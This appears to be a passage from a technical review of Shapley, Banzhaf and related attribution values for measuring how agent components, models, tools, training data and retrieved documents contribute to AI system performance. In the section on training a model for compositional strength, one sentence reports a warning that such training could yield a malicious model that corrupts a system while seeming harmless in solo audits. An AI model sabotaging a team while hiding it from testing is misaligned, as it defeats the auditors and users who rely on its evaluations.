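The result holds because noise does the most damage when it affects the coalitions with the greatest weight. Leave-one-out uses only one coalition for each player, so a small error in that coalition can reverse a ranking. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so it is not especially sensitive to an error in any one of them.

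With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins are equal, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Banzhaf values for the pipeline. Wang and Jia also acknowledge that other semivalues reach the same optimal margin by giving one weight to even-sized coalitions and another to odd-sized ones, though they see no natural reason to do this.

The theorem also doesn't apply to many comparisons, because the two players must differ at every coalition size. R and C both score zero alone, so they are not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ. The approver H and a model in the release gate are not τ-distinguishable either, even though H has a veto.

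Wang and Jia also assume that the noise is the worst possible and that the values are calculated from all coalitions. In practice, an analyst can repeat the runs that matter most. With ten players, the 1,024 runs needed for exact Banzhaf values would be enough to measure each of leave-one-out's 11 scores 93 times. If the errors are independent, averaging these measurements reduces the noise by a factor of almost ten, and leave-one-out overtakes the Shapley value in the table, though not the Banzhaf value.

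### Reusing each coalition

Data Banzhaf also has a simple estimator, which Wang and Jia call *maximum sample reuse*. The analyst forms m coalitions, tossing a coin for each player to decide whether it joins, and scores each coalition. A player's estimate is the average score of the coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that do not, so every score counts towards every player's estimate.

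Sample reuse uses each coalition's score for every player. The alternative is to score separate pairs of coalitions for each player, with and without that player. To estimate all n players' values to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, sample reuse needs on the order of log(n/δ)/ε² scores, and separate pairs need n times as many. The permutation method for Shapley values has no equally simple form of reuse. Wang and Jia show that no way of sampling coalitions makes a player's Shapley value equal to the average score of coalitions with the player minus the average score of those without. Reuse is still possible for Shapley values, since KernelSHAP also uses each score for every player.

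Sample reuse has a drawback that these worst-case bounds do not reflect. The pipeline is too small to need sampling, but it illustrates the problem. With 100 coalitions and exact scores, the standard error for C is 0.062, larger than its Banzhaf value of 0.04. About half of the coalitions lack G and score zero, so if G happens to be more common among those that contain C, the estimate attributes some of G's effect to C. Separate pairs cancel G's effect and give C a standard error of 0.010 with the same number of scores. Equal-weight regression, which estimates all the players' effects together, gives about 0.015.

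Reuse may also explain part of the difference between the rank correlations of 0.856 and 0.038. It averages the noise over all the scores when estimating each image's value, while permutation sampling uses only two scores per order for each image. The experiment therefore compares estimation methods as well as the values themselves.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the examples in 13 datasets, then tried to find them by looking for low values. The Banzhaf value did best on six of the 13. On another, a set of fraud records, it scored 0.47 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while the Shapley value scored 0.65.

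Later work qualifies the claim about noise. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), Li and Yu compared the Banzhaf value with a wider family in which players join with a probability that need not be 1/2, and found that the Banzhaf value is not always the most robust. They then modelled the noise instead of assuming the worst case, and proved that under their model and measure of robustness, the best semivalue belongs to this family. They also extended sample reuse to the whole family. Their result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes noise that affects the most damaging coalitions, and noise from real training is not targeted in that way.

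### When the choice of metric changes the ranking

Rankings can also change because the analyst chose a different score. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, ranked training examples for yes-or-no classifiers by their effect on accuracy and by their effect on the F1 score. F1 combines the fraction of "yes" predictions that are correct with the fraction of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds. Both are reasonable measures of a classifier, but the Kendall rank correlations between the two rankings varied widely:

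| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The classifiers had only 100 training examples and 50 test cases. The reported standard errors are at most 0.04, but they measure the variation between repeated estimates, not the uncertainty from using so few test cases.

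Tamine and colleagues explain the changes geometrically. Let λ be the fraction of test cases that the classifier correctly labels "yes", and γ the fraction that it labels "yes", correctly or not. They give each training example one value for its effect on λ and another for its effect on γ, and plot the two as a point in a plane. Because semivalues are additive, any metric that is a weighted sum of λ and γ corresponds to a direction in this plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Accuracy equals 2λ − γ plus a constant. F1 is not a weighted sum, but they approximate it by one, and the approximation depends only on λ.

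Changing the metric rotates the direction, and two examples swap places in the ranking when the direction becomes perpendicular to the line between them. Tamine and colleagues measure robustness by how far the direction can turn, on average, before a chosen number of pairs swap. The ranking is most robust when all the points lie on one line through the origin, and the Banzhaf value usually comes closest to this, with the Pol dataset as the exception. On Titanic, the effects on λ and γ agree best for medium-sized coalitions, which get most of the weight in the Banzhaf value. On Breast, they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue hardly matters.

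Tamine and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable when equally valid metrics produce different ones. They note that Diehl and Wilson (2025) found the same sensitivity to the choice of metric and argued that it lets people manipulate the values. For example, a data supplier who helps choose between accuracy and F1 could favor whichever gives its own data a higher value. But when two metrics measure different goals, as accuracy and ethics did in the medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, a change in the ranking can be useful information.

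### A million agents

Even sampling is too slow for a simulation with a million agents if every coalition requires a new run. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* avoids new runs by starting from recorded features of each agent, such as its number of followers or posts, and a formula f that turns all the features into one indicator. It compares the recorded features z with a baseline z⁰, usually zero, and increases all the agents' features together from the baseline to their recorded values. Agent i's Aumann–Shapley value is:

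φᵢ = Σ (zᵢ,d − z⁰d) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ,d dt

The sum runs over the agent's features d, and the derivative is evaluated at z⁰ + t(z − z⁰). The calculation resembles the average slope along the diagonal that gives the ordinary Shapley value, but here t scales the agents' features instead of their probability of being present. The values add up to the indicator's value at the recorded features minus its value at the baseline.

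For the "heat" of a discussion on Bluesky, the integral has a simple solution. Each user's share of the credit is the average of their shares of total reach, total posts on the topic and total replies received, all on a logarithmic scale. The calculation took about 9 milliseconds for a million users, while sampled Shapley values with 1,000 samples took about 15 minutes. Leave-one-out took 16 milliseconds, so much of the speed comes from having a formula for the indicator.

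The method assumes that f is smooth and that swapping two agents' features does not change its value. If an indicator has sudden jumps, the analyst must replace them with smooth approximations. A more serious limitation is that the method keeps the recorded features fixed. If one user's post prompted a thousand others, the method credits those posts to their own authors, even though they might not exist without the first. A user with many followers who never mentioned the topic still gets some credit for reach. The values therefore divide an indicator among the agents but do not show what would have happened without a particular agent.

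In the paper's tests, numerical integration agreed almost perfectly with the exact solutions. With language-model agents, the rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with sampled Shapley values in an economic simulation of ten households, and 0.96 in a social simulation of 20 agents. In a third simulation, with 1,000 agents, sampling was too slow for a comparison. The million-user results come from real Bluesky accounts, so nobody has yet tested the method on a million language-model agents.

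The choice of baseline matters as much here as the reference state does in a small team. In a sample of 10,000 Bluesky users, replacing the zero baseline with the average user hardly changed the ranking, but using each user's first-day features produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.08. The paper attributes this difference to daily fluctuations and uses zero throughout. However, a researcher would need the first-day baseline to find out which users drove the change since the first day.

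## Measuring the influence of models, agents and tools

Researchers applied the Shapley value to groups of models before language models became common. In 2021, Benedek Rozemberczki and Rik Sarkar defined *ensemble games*, in which the players are trained classifiers that jointly label an item yes or no. They proposed using the classifiers' Shapley values to choose a smaller group that still performs well. Removing a classifier from such an ensemble does not change what the others predict, whereas the parts of an agent affect one another, and adding one can make the whole system worse.

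### An agent with five optional parts

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect in an agent built from five blocks of prompt text. The tool-use block describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The other four tell the model to plan each action, keep a record of facts, reason in fixed steps, and reflect on what it has just observed. A part is absent when the prompt omits its block.

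Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score was F1, which here measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. Liu also calculated Shapley values for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored by accuracy. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out columns below follow from Liu's 32 HotpotQA scores:

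| Part | Shapley, HotpotQA | Banzhaf, HotpotQA | Leave-one-out, HotpotQA | Shapley, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.194 |
| Reasoning | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.019 | −0.044 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.033 | −0.003 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, the agent scored 0.047 with no parts, 0.210 with all five and 0.284 with tool use alone. Liu acknowledges that tool use gets part of its high value simply because the agent has no command for submitting an answer without it. Its value therefore combines the benefit of searching with the benefit of being able to reply.

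Liu also fitted a sum of separate effects to the 32 scores. It explained 92% of their variance, and Liu concluded that engineers can assess each part independently. But tool use alone explains about 86% of the variance, so the good fit is weak evidence that the other four parts don't interact.

### What a negative value means

A negative value means that adding the part lowers the score on average. Values cannot be negative in the release gate, where an extra yes never stops a release, but they can be when v is a measured score. Planning lowered the HotpotQA score in 15 of the 16 combinations it could join, so its value of −0.029 is a fair summary of its effect.

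Negative values also make shares hard to interpret. Tool use has a value of 0.177, which is more than the full agent's entire gain of 0.163 over the bare agent. Liu reports that tool use captures 70% of the total, but that total is the sum of the absolute values. If a company paid suppliers by these values, the supplier of the planning block would owe the company money because that block's value is negative.

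Removing a part with a positive Shapley value can still raise the score. On HotpotQA, deleting the two parts with negative values would raise the score from 0.210 to 0.271, leaving tool use, reasoning and reflection. Deleting reasoning and reflection as well, although their values are positive, would raise it to 0.284. Reasoning has a positive value mainly because it adds 0.052 to an agent with no other parts and 0.068 to an agent with all the others, and Shapley's formula gives each of these cases a weight of 1/5. Added to tool use alone, it lowers the score by 0.067.

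As with the pipeline's retriever, the leave-one-out drop is the better guide to which parts to remove, and an engineer should measure it again after each removal. A part may also be worth removing if its small gain doesn't justify its cost.

On GSM8K, planning's value of −0.057 understates the harm it did to the full agent. Removing planning raised accuracy from 24% to 42%. Tool use alone reached 22%, while the best combination, tool use with reasoning and reflection, reached 43%. Adding reflection to tool use raised accuracy to 33%, and adding reasoning to that pair gives the best combination. These results contradict Liu's argument that an engineer who started with tool use and added one part at a time would stop at once because each possible first addition lowers accuracy.

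### How much of this is noise

The HotpotQA values come from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations with ten seeds. Tool use alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full agent, and did better with eight of the ten seeds. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). But tool use alone was not clearly better than tool use with reasoning and reflection, which averaged 0.220. Removing those two parts, which have positive values, may therefore save only their running cost.

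Other differences disappeared when averaged over more seeds. With the first seed, the agent with everything except memory scored 0.254, which was 0.044 more than the full agent, so memory seemed to lower the score. Over ten seeds, the agent without memory averaged 0.170, and adding memory raised the average by 0.007. An engineer who removed memory because of the first run would probably have gained nothing.

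The Shapley values are steadier because each one averages 16 differences, and no plausible amount of noise would move tool use out of first place. Planning's value is less certain. Liu gives it a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003, but used a single seed, so the interval leaves out variation between runs. When Liu reworded the prompts in three ways, tool use alone beat the full agent each time, but the rankings of six combinations agreed only weakly, with Spearman correlations between 0.14 and 0.49.

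### Larger models

Adding reflection to tool use raised the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with Llama-3.1-70B and lowered it by the same amount with the 8B model. With the 70B model, tool use with reflection tied for the best score, 0.441, while the full agent scored 0.372. This gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the 70B results come from a single seed.

Liu's 70B scores also include a case where the Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in sign. Reflection raised the score in 12 of the 16 combinations it could join, and its Banzhaf value is 0.017. Its Shapley value is −0.001 because it lowered the score of both the bare agent and the agent with all the other parts. Those two combinations together have 2/5 of the Shapley weight but only 1/8 of the Banzhaf weight. An engineer who discarded reflection because of its Shapley value would lose both configurations that tied for the best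 score, and the best remaining configuration scores 0.429.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored almost the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with the full agent (0.398). Liu tested only eight combinations with this model, too few to calculate Shapley values. Liu suggests that redundant instructions harm more capable models less. This seems plausible, but the three models differ in much more than capability.

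### Solo scores and contributions to a group

Feng and colleagues tested whether a model's benchmark score predicts its contribution when the players are whole models. They used 12 datasets, 12 methods of collaboration and five pools of models. The pools ranged from four specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B to three commercial models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. To leave a model out of a coalition, they removed it from the pool and ran the method with the rest.

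In one of the methods, a model merges the best answers into one, and by default this is the first model in the pool. Leaving that model out would have changed both the pool and the model that does the merging, so Feng and colleagues assigned the merging to a fixed outside model.

Solo scores did not significantly predict leave-one-out drops in 12 of 15 combinations, including all nine with general-purpose models. This is weaker evidence that solo scores fail to predict contribution if "contribution" means the Shapley value, which leave-one-out only approximates. Feng and colleagues compared leave-one-out with exact values in the pool of four Qwen models, using four datasets and four methods. Across the 64 results, its correlation was 0.66 with the Shapley value and 0.61 with the Banzhaf value, and the rank correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31. A correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of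 the variation unexplained, although Feng and colleagues describe leave-one-out as tracking the exact value closely. The fit may be better in teams with a clear hierarchy, where *Agent That Matters* calls leave-one-out a reliable proxy.

Leave-one-out also omits a model's solo score, which the Shapley value includes. In a pool of n models, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/n to the difference between the model's solo score and the score assigned to an empty pool. That weight is one third for the three commercial models. Exact Shapley values would therefore probably show a stronger relationship with solo scores than Feng and colleagues found.

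Another problem is that each of the study's correlations combines results from several datasets, and solo scores depend heavily on the dataset. Qwen 3.6 27B, used in a later experiment, scored 0.78 on its own on questions about world cultures and 0.02 on ranking genes. If every model does well on an easy dataset, removing one barely lowers the system's score there, so combining datasets can hide an advantage that stronger models have within each one. The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a model's benchmark score alone is a poor guide to what a system would lose by dropping it.

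### Training a model to contribute

Feng and colleagues then trained a model to increase its own leave-one-out drop, which they call its compositional strength. They placed Qwen 3.6 27B in a system with three larger models, which they did not train. The obvious reward for a run is R − b, where R is the score of the system's answer and b is the average score of the other three models without Qwen on the same question. Calculating b would require extra runs.

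Their training algorithm makes these runs unnecessary. It runs the system eight times on each question and compares each run's reward with the average. In the simplest case, the learning signal for run j is:

(Rⱼ − b) − average of (R − b) = Rⱼ − average of R

The term b cancels because it is the same for every run on that question. The method therefore amounts to reinforcement learning on the whole system's score. Each text Qwen writes during a run gets the same reward, even if Qwen's own answer was wrong. Since the other models never change, any increase in the system's score also increases Qwen's leave-one-out drop.

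Across eight tasks and three methods of collaboration, training raised the system's average score by 4.0 to 5.4 percentage points. The trained system was the best in 21 of the 24 cases and never did worse than the untrained one. The individual gains are less certain, because the 95% interval for the trained system lies entirely above the untrained system's score in only 11 cases.

Rewarding Qwen for its own correct answers usually helped the system too, but sometimes harmed it. On a set of multilingual questions, one such method raised Qwen's solo accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered the accuracy of one system containing it by 3.6 points. Training to improve the system's score also improved Qwen's solo score in 21 of 24 cases, by 5.3 points on average.

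Individual answers show how a model can be right and still fail to help. Before training, the system got 4.7% to 5.1% of questions wrong that Qwen answered correctly alone, depending on the method. After training, this fell to between 3.6% and 4.0%. An untrained Qwen could also mislead the others. On one chemistry question, the three other models all proposed the correct answer, but the system adopted Qwen's wrong one. Feng and colleagues warn that the same kind of training could teach a malicious model to corrupt a system while appearing harmless by itself, so an auditor who tested it only on its own could miss the danger.

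### Upgrades as players

A company with a working system may want to know which component's model to upgrade. *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* addresses this question with a method called ShapleyFlow and CapaBench, a set of more than 1,500 tasks. Each player is an upgrade from Llama3-8B to a stronger model in one of four components (planning, reasoning, action or reflection). The method tests every coalition of upgrades, and the Shapley values divide the improvement over the starting system among them.

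For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems, the paper gives the accuracy of all 16 coalitions. It rises from 21.6% with no upgrades to 84.4% with all four. The contributions below, in percentage points, follow from those results:

| Component | Upgraded first | Shapley value | Upgraded last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Action | 37.2 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
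| Reflection | 0 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

Each upgrade helps more when the other components are already upgraded. A company that tried one upgrade at a time on the original system would reject the planning and reflection upgrades, although together they raise accuracy from 69.6% to 84.4% once reasoning and action have been upgraded. The 3.2-point drop from upgrading planning alone is only eight problems, so it could easily be noise, but the joint gain is 37 problems.

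Stronger models did not always help. In ticket ordering, Llama3-70B had a value of −0.275 as the action component, and switching all four components to it reduced the success rate from 19.9% to 1.6%. The action component has to issue commands in an exact format, so a generally better model could still fail if it formats them incorrectly.

*Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* also uses the values to choose a mixture of models. For each component, it selects whichever of nine models has the highest Shapley value there. The table compares the measured scores of these mixtures with the best single model and with the score that one would expect from adding the four selected values to the starting score:

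| Task | Expected from the values (%) | Mixture (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 62.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Navigation | 78.9 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Ticket ordering | 95.8 | 67.2 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 96.1 | 83.8 | 86.6 |
| Theorem proving | 86.6 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Robot cooperation | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Operating system | 65.4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

The mixtures beat the best single model on four of the seven tasks and matched it on two. One of the two was robot cooperation, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest value for every component, so the mixture used only that model. On mathematics, using Qwen2.5-32B throughout worked better than the mixture, although the paper describes its mixtures as consistently reaching the strongest results.

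Adding the selected values overestimated the mixture's score by 29 points in ticket ordering because the values come from different games. GPT-4-turbo's value for reasoning, for example, averages over systems in which the other components use either GPT-4-turbo or Llama3-8B. It doesn't measure how well GPT-4-turbo reasons from a plan written by Mixtral, the planner chosen for the mixture. Additivity doesn't justify adding these values, since it applies only to games with the same players. The paper calls the selection rule a heuristic, so the values are better for choosing a few mixtures to test than for predicting how well they will work.

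How models rank also depends on the starting model. When GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced Llama3-8B as the starting model in the paper's robot cooperation experiments, 92% of the pairs of models kept their order for reasoning, but only 72% did for planning.

### Tools scored by resemblance

An engineer may also want to know which of an agent's tools affected a particular answer. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the tools as players and reruns the agent with some of them unavailable. The coalition function compares each answer with the one the agent gave when it had every tool. It converts both answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The method can be used on almost any request because it doesn't require a known correct answer.

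Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from the benchmark API-Bank, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. For each request, the method samples about 130 of the 256 possible coalitions of these tools. In one test, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and an alarm, to three useful ones. The tool needed for each request had an average value of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools, and ranked first for six of the seven requests.

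These values measure resemblance to the full system's answer, which always scores 1 even if it is wrong. Suppose a stock-price tool returns last year's price, and without it the agent would say it doesn't know. The tool gets a high value because it changes the answer a lot, even though it makes the answer worse. A tool that corrects one digit could get a low value, because the answers with and without it would otherwise be identical.

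Horovicz's check on the method has the same limitation. Removing the highest-valued tool caused an average "quality drop" of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-valued tool, but this drop also measures loss of resemblance. The test confirms that the values identify the tools that change the answer. To find out which tools improve it, an engineer could use the same sampling but would have to score answers for correctness instead of resemblance.

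### Where the results agree

In the studies that score individual parts, one or two parts usually have most of the influence: tool use in Liu's agent, action or reasoning in most of the upgraded workflows, and the orchestrator in the teams that Lu and colleagues studied. Some of this dominance comes from the reference state, as when an agent without tools cannot submit an answer. But action also dominated the mathematics workflow, where every coalition could still run with the weaker model, so broken systems do not explain all of the dominance.

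The results also give little reason to add parts by default. Liu's results with the 8B model are one example. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* also found that, in systems that automate machine-learning work, coordination between agents could hurt as often as it helped. Feedback over repeated attempts contributed more in those systems than a complex design did.

The less influential parts do not rank consistently across tasks. Reflection was almost worthless to Liu's agent on HotpotQA but was the second most valuable part on GSM8K. Many of these smaller values also come from about 100 questions or a single run.

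All these games have at most eight players, and Liu's agent had only four steps to answer. Most of the exact Shapley values come from old or small models. Feng and colleagues included much stronger commercial models, but measured their contributions only by leave-one-out and in a pool of three. Claude Haiku 4.5's nearly equal scores suggest that the harm Liu found from extra prompt text may matter less in newer systems. It is much less clear whether the same is true of extra agents and tools on tasks that take hundreds of steps.

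## Measuring the influence of data

Data enters a composite system through training and retrieval. Training examples shape a model's weights and so affect every answer the model gives, while a retrieved document affects only the answer it is retrieved for. An engineer has to retrain the model to remove a training example but only has to rerun one question to remove a retrieved document, so the two kinds of data need separate cooperative games.

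### Retraining on subsets

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced Data Shapley, which applies Shapley values to training examples, in *What is your data worth?* The players are single examples or sources of many examples, such as health centres. v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S alone, as in the later Data Banzhaf. The learning algorithm and the score are fixed, not players, so the same patient's record can have different values for a simple statistical model and a neural network.

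Ghorbani and Zou claim that the null player axiom, symmetry and additivity determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor. This is wrong, because the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out also satisfy all three. Any reason to prefer the Shapley value to leave-one-out must therefore come from the efficiency axiom or from results.

Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled some examples and then inspected the lowest-valued examples first. This found the errors quickly for all three models, while leave-one-out did little better than random inspection for two of them. They also valued 22 British health centres by their contribution to predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. They suggest that differences between Nottingham's patients and the full data explain this. For example, age was the best predictor in the full data, but in Nottingham the patients with and without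 a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

Each marginal contribution requires training a model, which rules out the method for large models. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of training runs by sampling joining orders and stopping each order once the score is close to that of the full data. This works for a small model and a thousand patients. But GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, takes about four days to train on one graphics processor. Even if the players were just the 16 domains of its training text, such as scientific papers and web pages, training a model for each of the 65,536 coalitions at four days each would take over 700 years on that processor.

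Retraining also measures an example's average contribution across all the models that an algorithm might produce from different subsets of the training data, but a copyright owner or an auditor usually wants to know how the example influenced the one model that a company deployed.

### Valuing examples during one training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, proposed *In-Run Data Shapley*, which needs no retraining. A model learns through many small updates, each calculated from a batch of examples. Every example has a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's loss (its prediction error) on that example. The update moves the weights against the sum of the batch's gradients, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The method treats each update as a small game:

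1. Take the weights as they stand before the update, and measure the loss on separate validation text.
2. Define v(S) as the fall in that loss if only the examples in S contributed to this update.
3. Approximate v by a simple formula and calculate each example's Shapley value from it.
4. Add up each example's values over all updates, which additivity allows.

The first-order approximation treats the loss as linear near the current weights. An example's value is then the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the validation text's gradient. This value is positive when training on the example also lowers the loss on the validation text. The second-order approximation includes the curvature of the loss, so it accounts for overlap between examples.

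To see the difference, suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 0, and a validation loss of (1 − w)²/2, and that three examples in a batch would move w by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1. The first-order values are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.3. But moving w to 0.3 reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.245, a drop of only 0.255. The second-order values are 0.17, 0.17 and −0.085, which add up to exactly 0.255. In tests on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss and the second-order one within 4%.

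Calculating a separate gradient for every example would be slow. However, in a linear layer, each example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the two inputs times the dot product of the two error signals. With this shortcut, the first-order method adds almost nothing to training time, and the second-order method roughly doubles it.

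Examples do not interact in the first-order game, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are identical for each update. In the second-order game, examples interact only in pairs, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are still equal. The first-order formula is also the same as an idealised version of TracIn, a 2020 method derived without game theory.

### What a run-specific value measures

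The values add up to the fall in validation loss over the whole run, apart from approximation error. They describe only that run, which suits an auditor of a deployed model, but they do not measure how the model would have differed if an example had been left out of training. This is because each update's game starts from weights that all the earlier data produced. If training on an early example made later examples useful, all the credit for the later updates still goes to the later examples.

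This limit is more serious when a model influences its own later training data, as when it learns from its own attempts at a task. Removing an example would then also change the examples that came after it, and the recorded run does not contain the changed examples. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that In-Run Data Shapley and similar methods treat the supply of data as independent of the model.

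The method also needs the validation text before training starts. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training so an analyst can approximate the values for a text that arrives later.

In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text, without its copyrighted parts. They had GPT-4 write variations on a training document, used each variation as validation text, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 documents. The original ranked first for partial copies and close paraphrases. For new text on a similar topic, its average rank was 142 with second-order values and 292 with an *influence function*, which estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. BM25, a search formula that compares the words in two texts, ranked it about 20,900th.

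Wang and colleagues conclude that owners of training data deserve compensation even for outputs that do not resemble their work, but their experiment does not establish this. The document ranked 142nd out of 320,000, so it was more relevant than almost all the others, but its share of the fall in loss could still be tiny.

The values also changed during training. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages helped in the first few updates, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues used the Pile's own validation set, about 16% of the training documents had negative second-order values. After they removed these documents and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer updates to reach the same test loss. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

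### Tests on language models

The fast formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the update is proportional to the sum of the gradients. Most language model developers use Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Wang and colleagues used the SGD formula as a substitute and reported that it worked.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam. The correlation of about 0.11 between the SGD values and true contributions, given in its abstract, comes from comparing two separate training runs. Within a single Adam run, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of examples on individual updates, compared with over 0.99 for the new formula.

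They also found a correlation of only 0.06 between retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam, and concluded that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That may be true, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it, because in Wang and Jia's experiment, Shapley values agreed just as poorly between runs that differed only in the randomness of training.

Ding and colleagues repeated the search for source documents with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, and about 1,000 training texts. The average ranks of the original, rounded to whole numbers, were:

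| Validation text | In-Run, Adam formula | In-Run, SGD formula | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | 3 | 166 | 141 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 150 | 152 | 1 |
| Loose paraphrase | 97 | 193 | 153 | 170 |
| Similar topic | 69 | 233 | 150 | 328 |

The SGD formula failed here even on partial copies, although it had ranked them first among 320,000 documents in the earlier study. The mismatch between the formula and the Adam optimizer can't fully explain the failure, because Wang and colleagues accepted the same mismatch. The two studies also used different models and amounts of text. Before relying on such values, an engineer should check whether the values can be used to find a few known sources in the same system.

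Errors grow when a method follows an example's effect to the end of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed examples from single updates, continued training, and compared the results with estimates from a related method. For Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation was 0.16 to 0.33 when the method assumed SGD and 0.28 to 0.67 when it accounted for the actual optimiser. The estimates were worst at high learning rates and for examples used early in the run. In-Run values avoid this accumulation of errors only because they leave out the later effects.

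In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could find the documents that had taught a model a fact. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC, a form of influence function for large networks, found 70% of these documents when one document taught each fact and 45% when 50 did. The share found by TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25, a keyword-search method, did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

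Yu and colleagues tested the plain dot product of gradients, which first-order In-Run Data Shapley values add up over a training run. They did not test In-Run Data Shapley itself. In one setting, the dot product found only 1% of the right documents. Most words in a document have nothing to do with the fact, and together they outweigh the few that do. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts confidently. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss to correct for this and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the method found all the right documents.

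Confident predictions may affect In-Run values less, because these values use gradients computed while the model was still learning. Applying the correction would also mean that the values no longer add up to the fall in loss, because they would no longer use the gradients that changed the weights.

Data can also get a high value for a reason the user did not intend. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that the format of the answers, rather than the content of the task, determines how similar two gradients are. Multiple-choice chemistry questions could therefore get a high value for a multiple-choice history test. If the questions lowered the loss by teaching the format, the value is correct, but it does not show that they taught the model any history.

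Choosing the examples with the highest values is sometimes no better than choosing at random. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that the top examples may all help with the same kind of test case, and once the model handles that kind, most of them add nothing. They propose calculating separate values for each test case and combining them with diminishing returns, so that examples that help with neglected cases gain priority. Earlier work they review found that Data Shapley selects well when the data contains many bad examples. The values are therefore more reliable for finding data to discard than for choosing the best data to keep.

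Since the methods give different results, people in a dispute over royalties could report only the result that favours them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this and recommends against relying on a single type of method.

### Retrieved documents as players

To measure the influence of retrieved passages, an engineer treats them as the players and keeps the question and the generator fixed. The engineer scores a coalition by giving the generator only the passages in it, grading the answer, and subtracting the grade of the answer generated with no passages. Scoring every coalition of ten passages takes 1,024 answers to a single question, which is too slow and expensive for a company that wants to pay publishers for every answer its search engine gives.

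*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids the reruns by using a different value function, v. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's score for a point is the highest score among its sources, and v is the weighted sum of these scores across all points.

Suppose an answer has one key point, and three sources score 0.9, 0.6 and 0 for how well they support it. The first two sources both cover the range from 0 to 0.6, so they split it equally and get 0.3 each. Only the first source covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.3. The Shapley values are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Leave-one-out would give 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second source's publisher would get nothing for a passage that could have supported most of the point.

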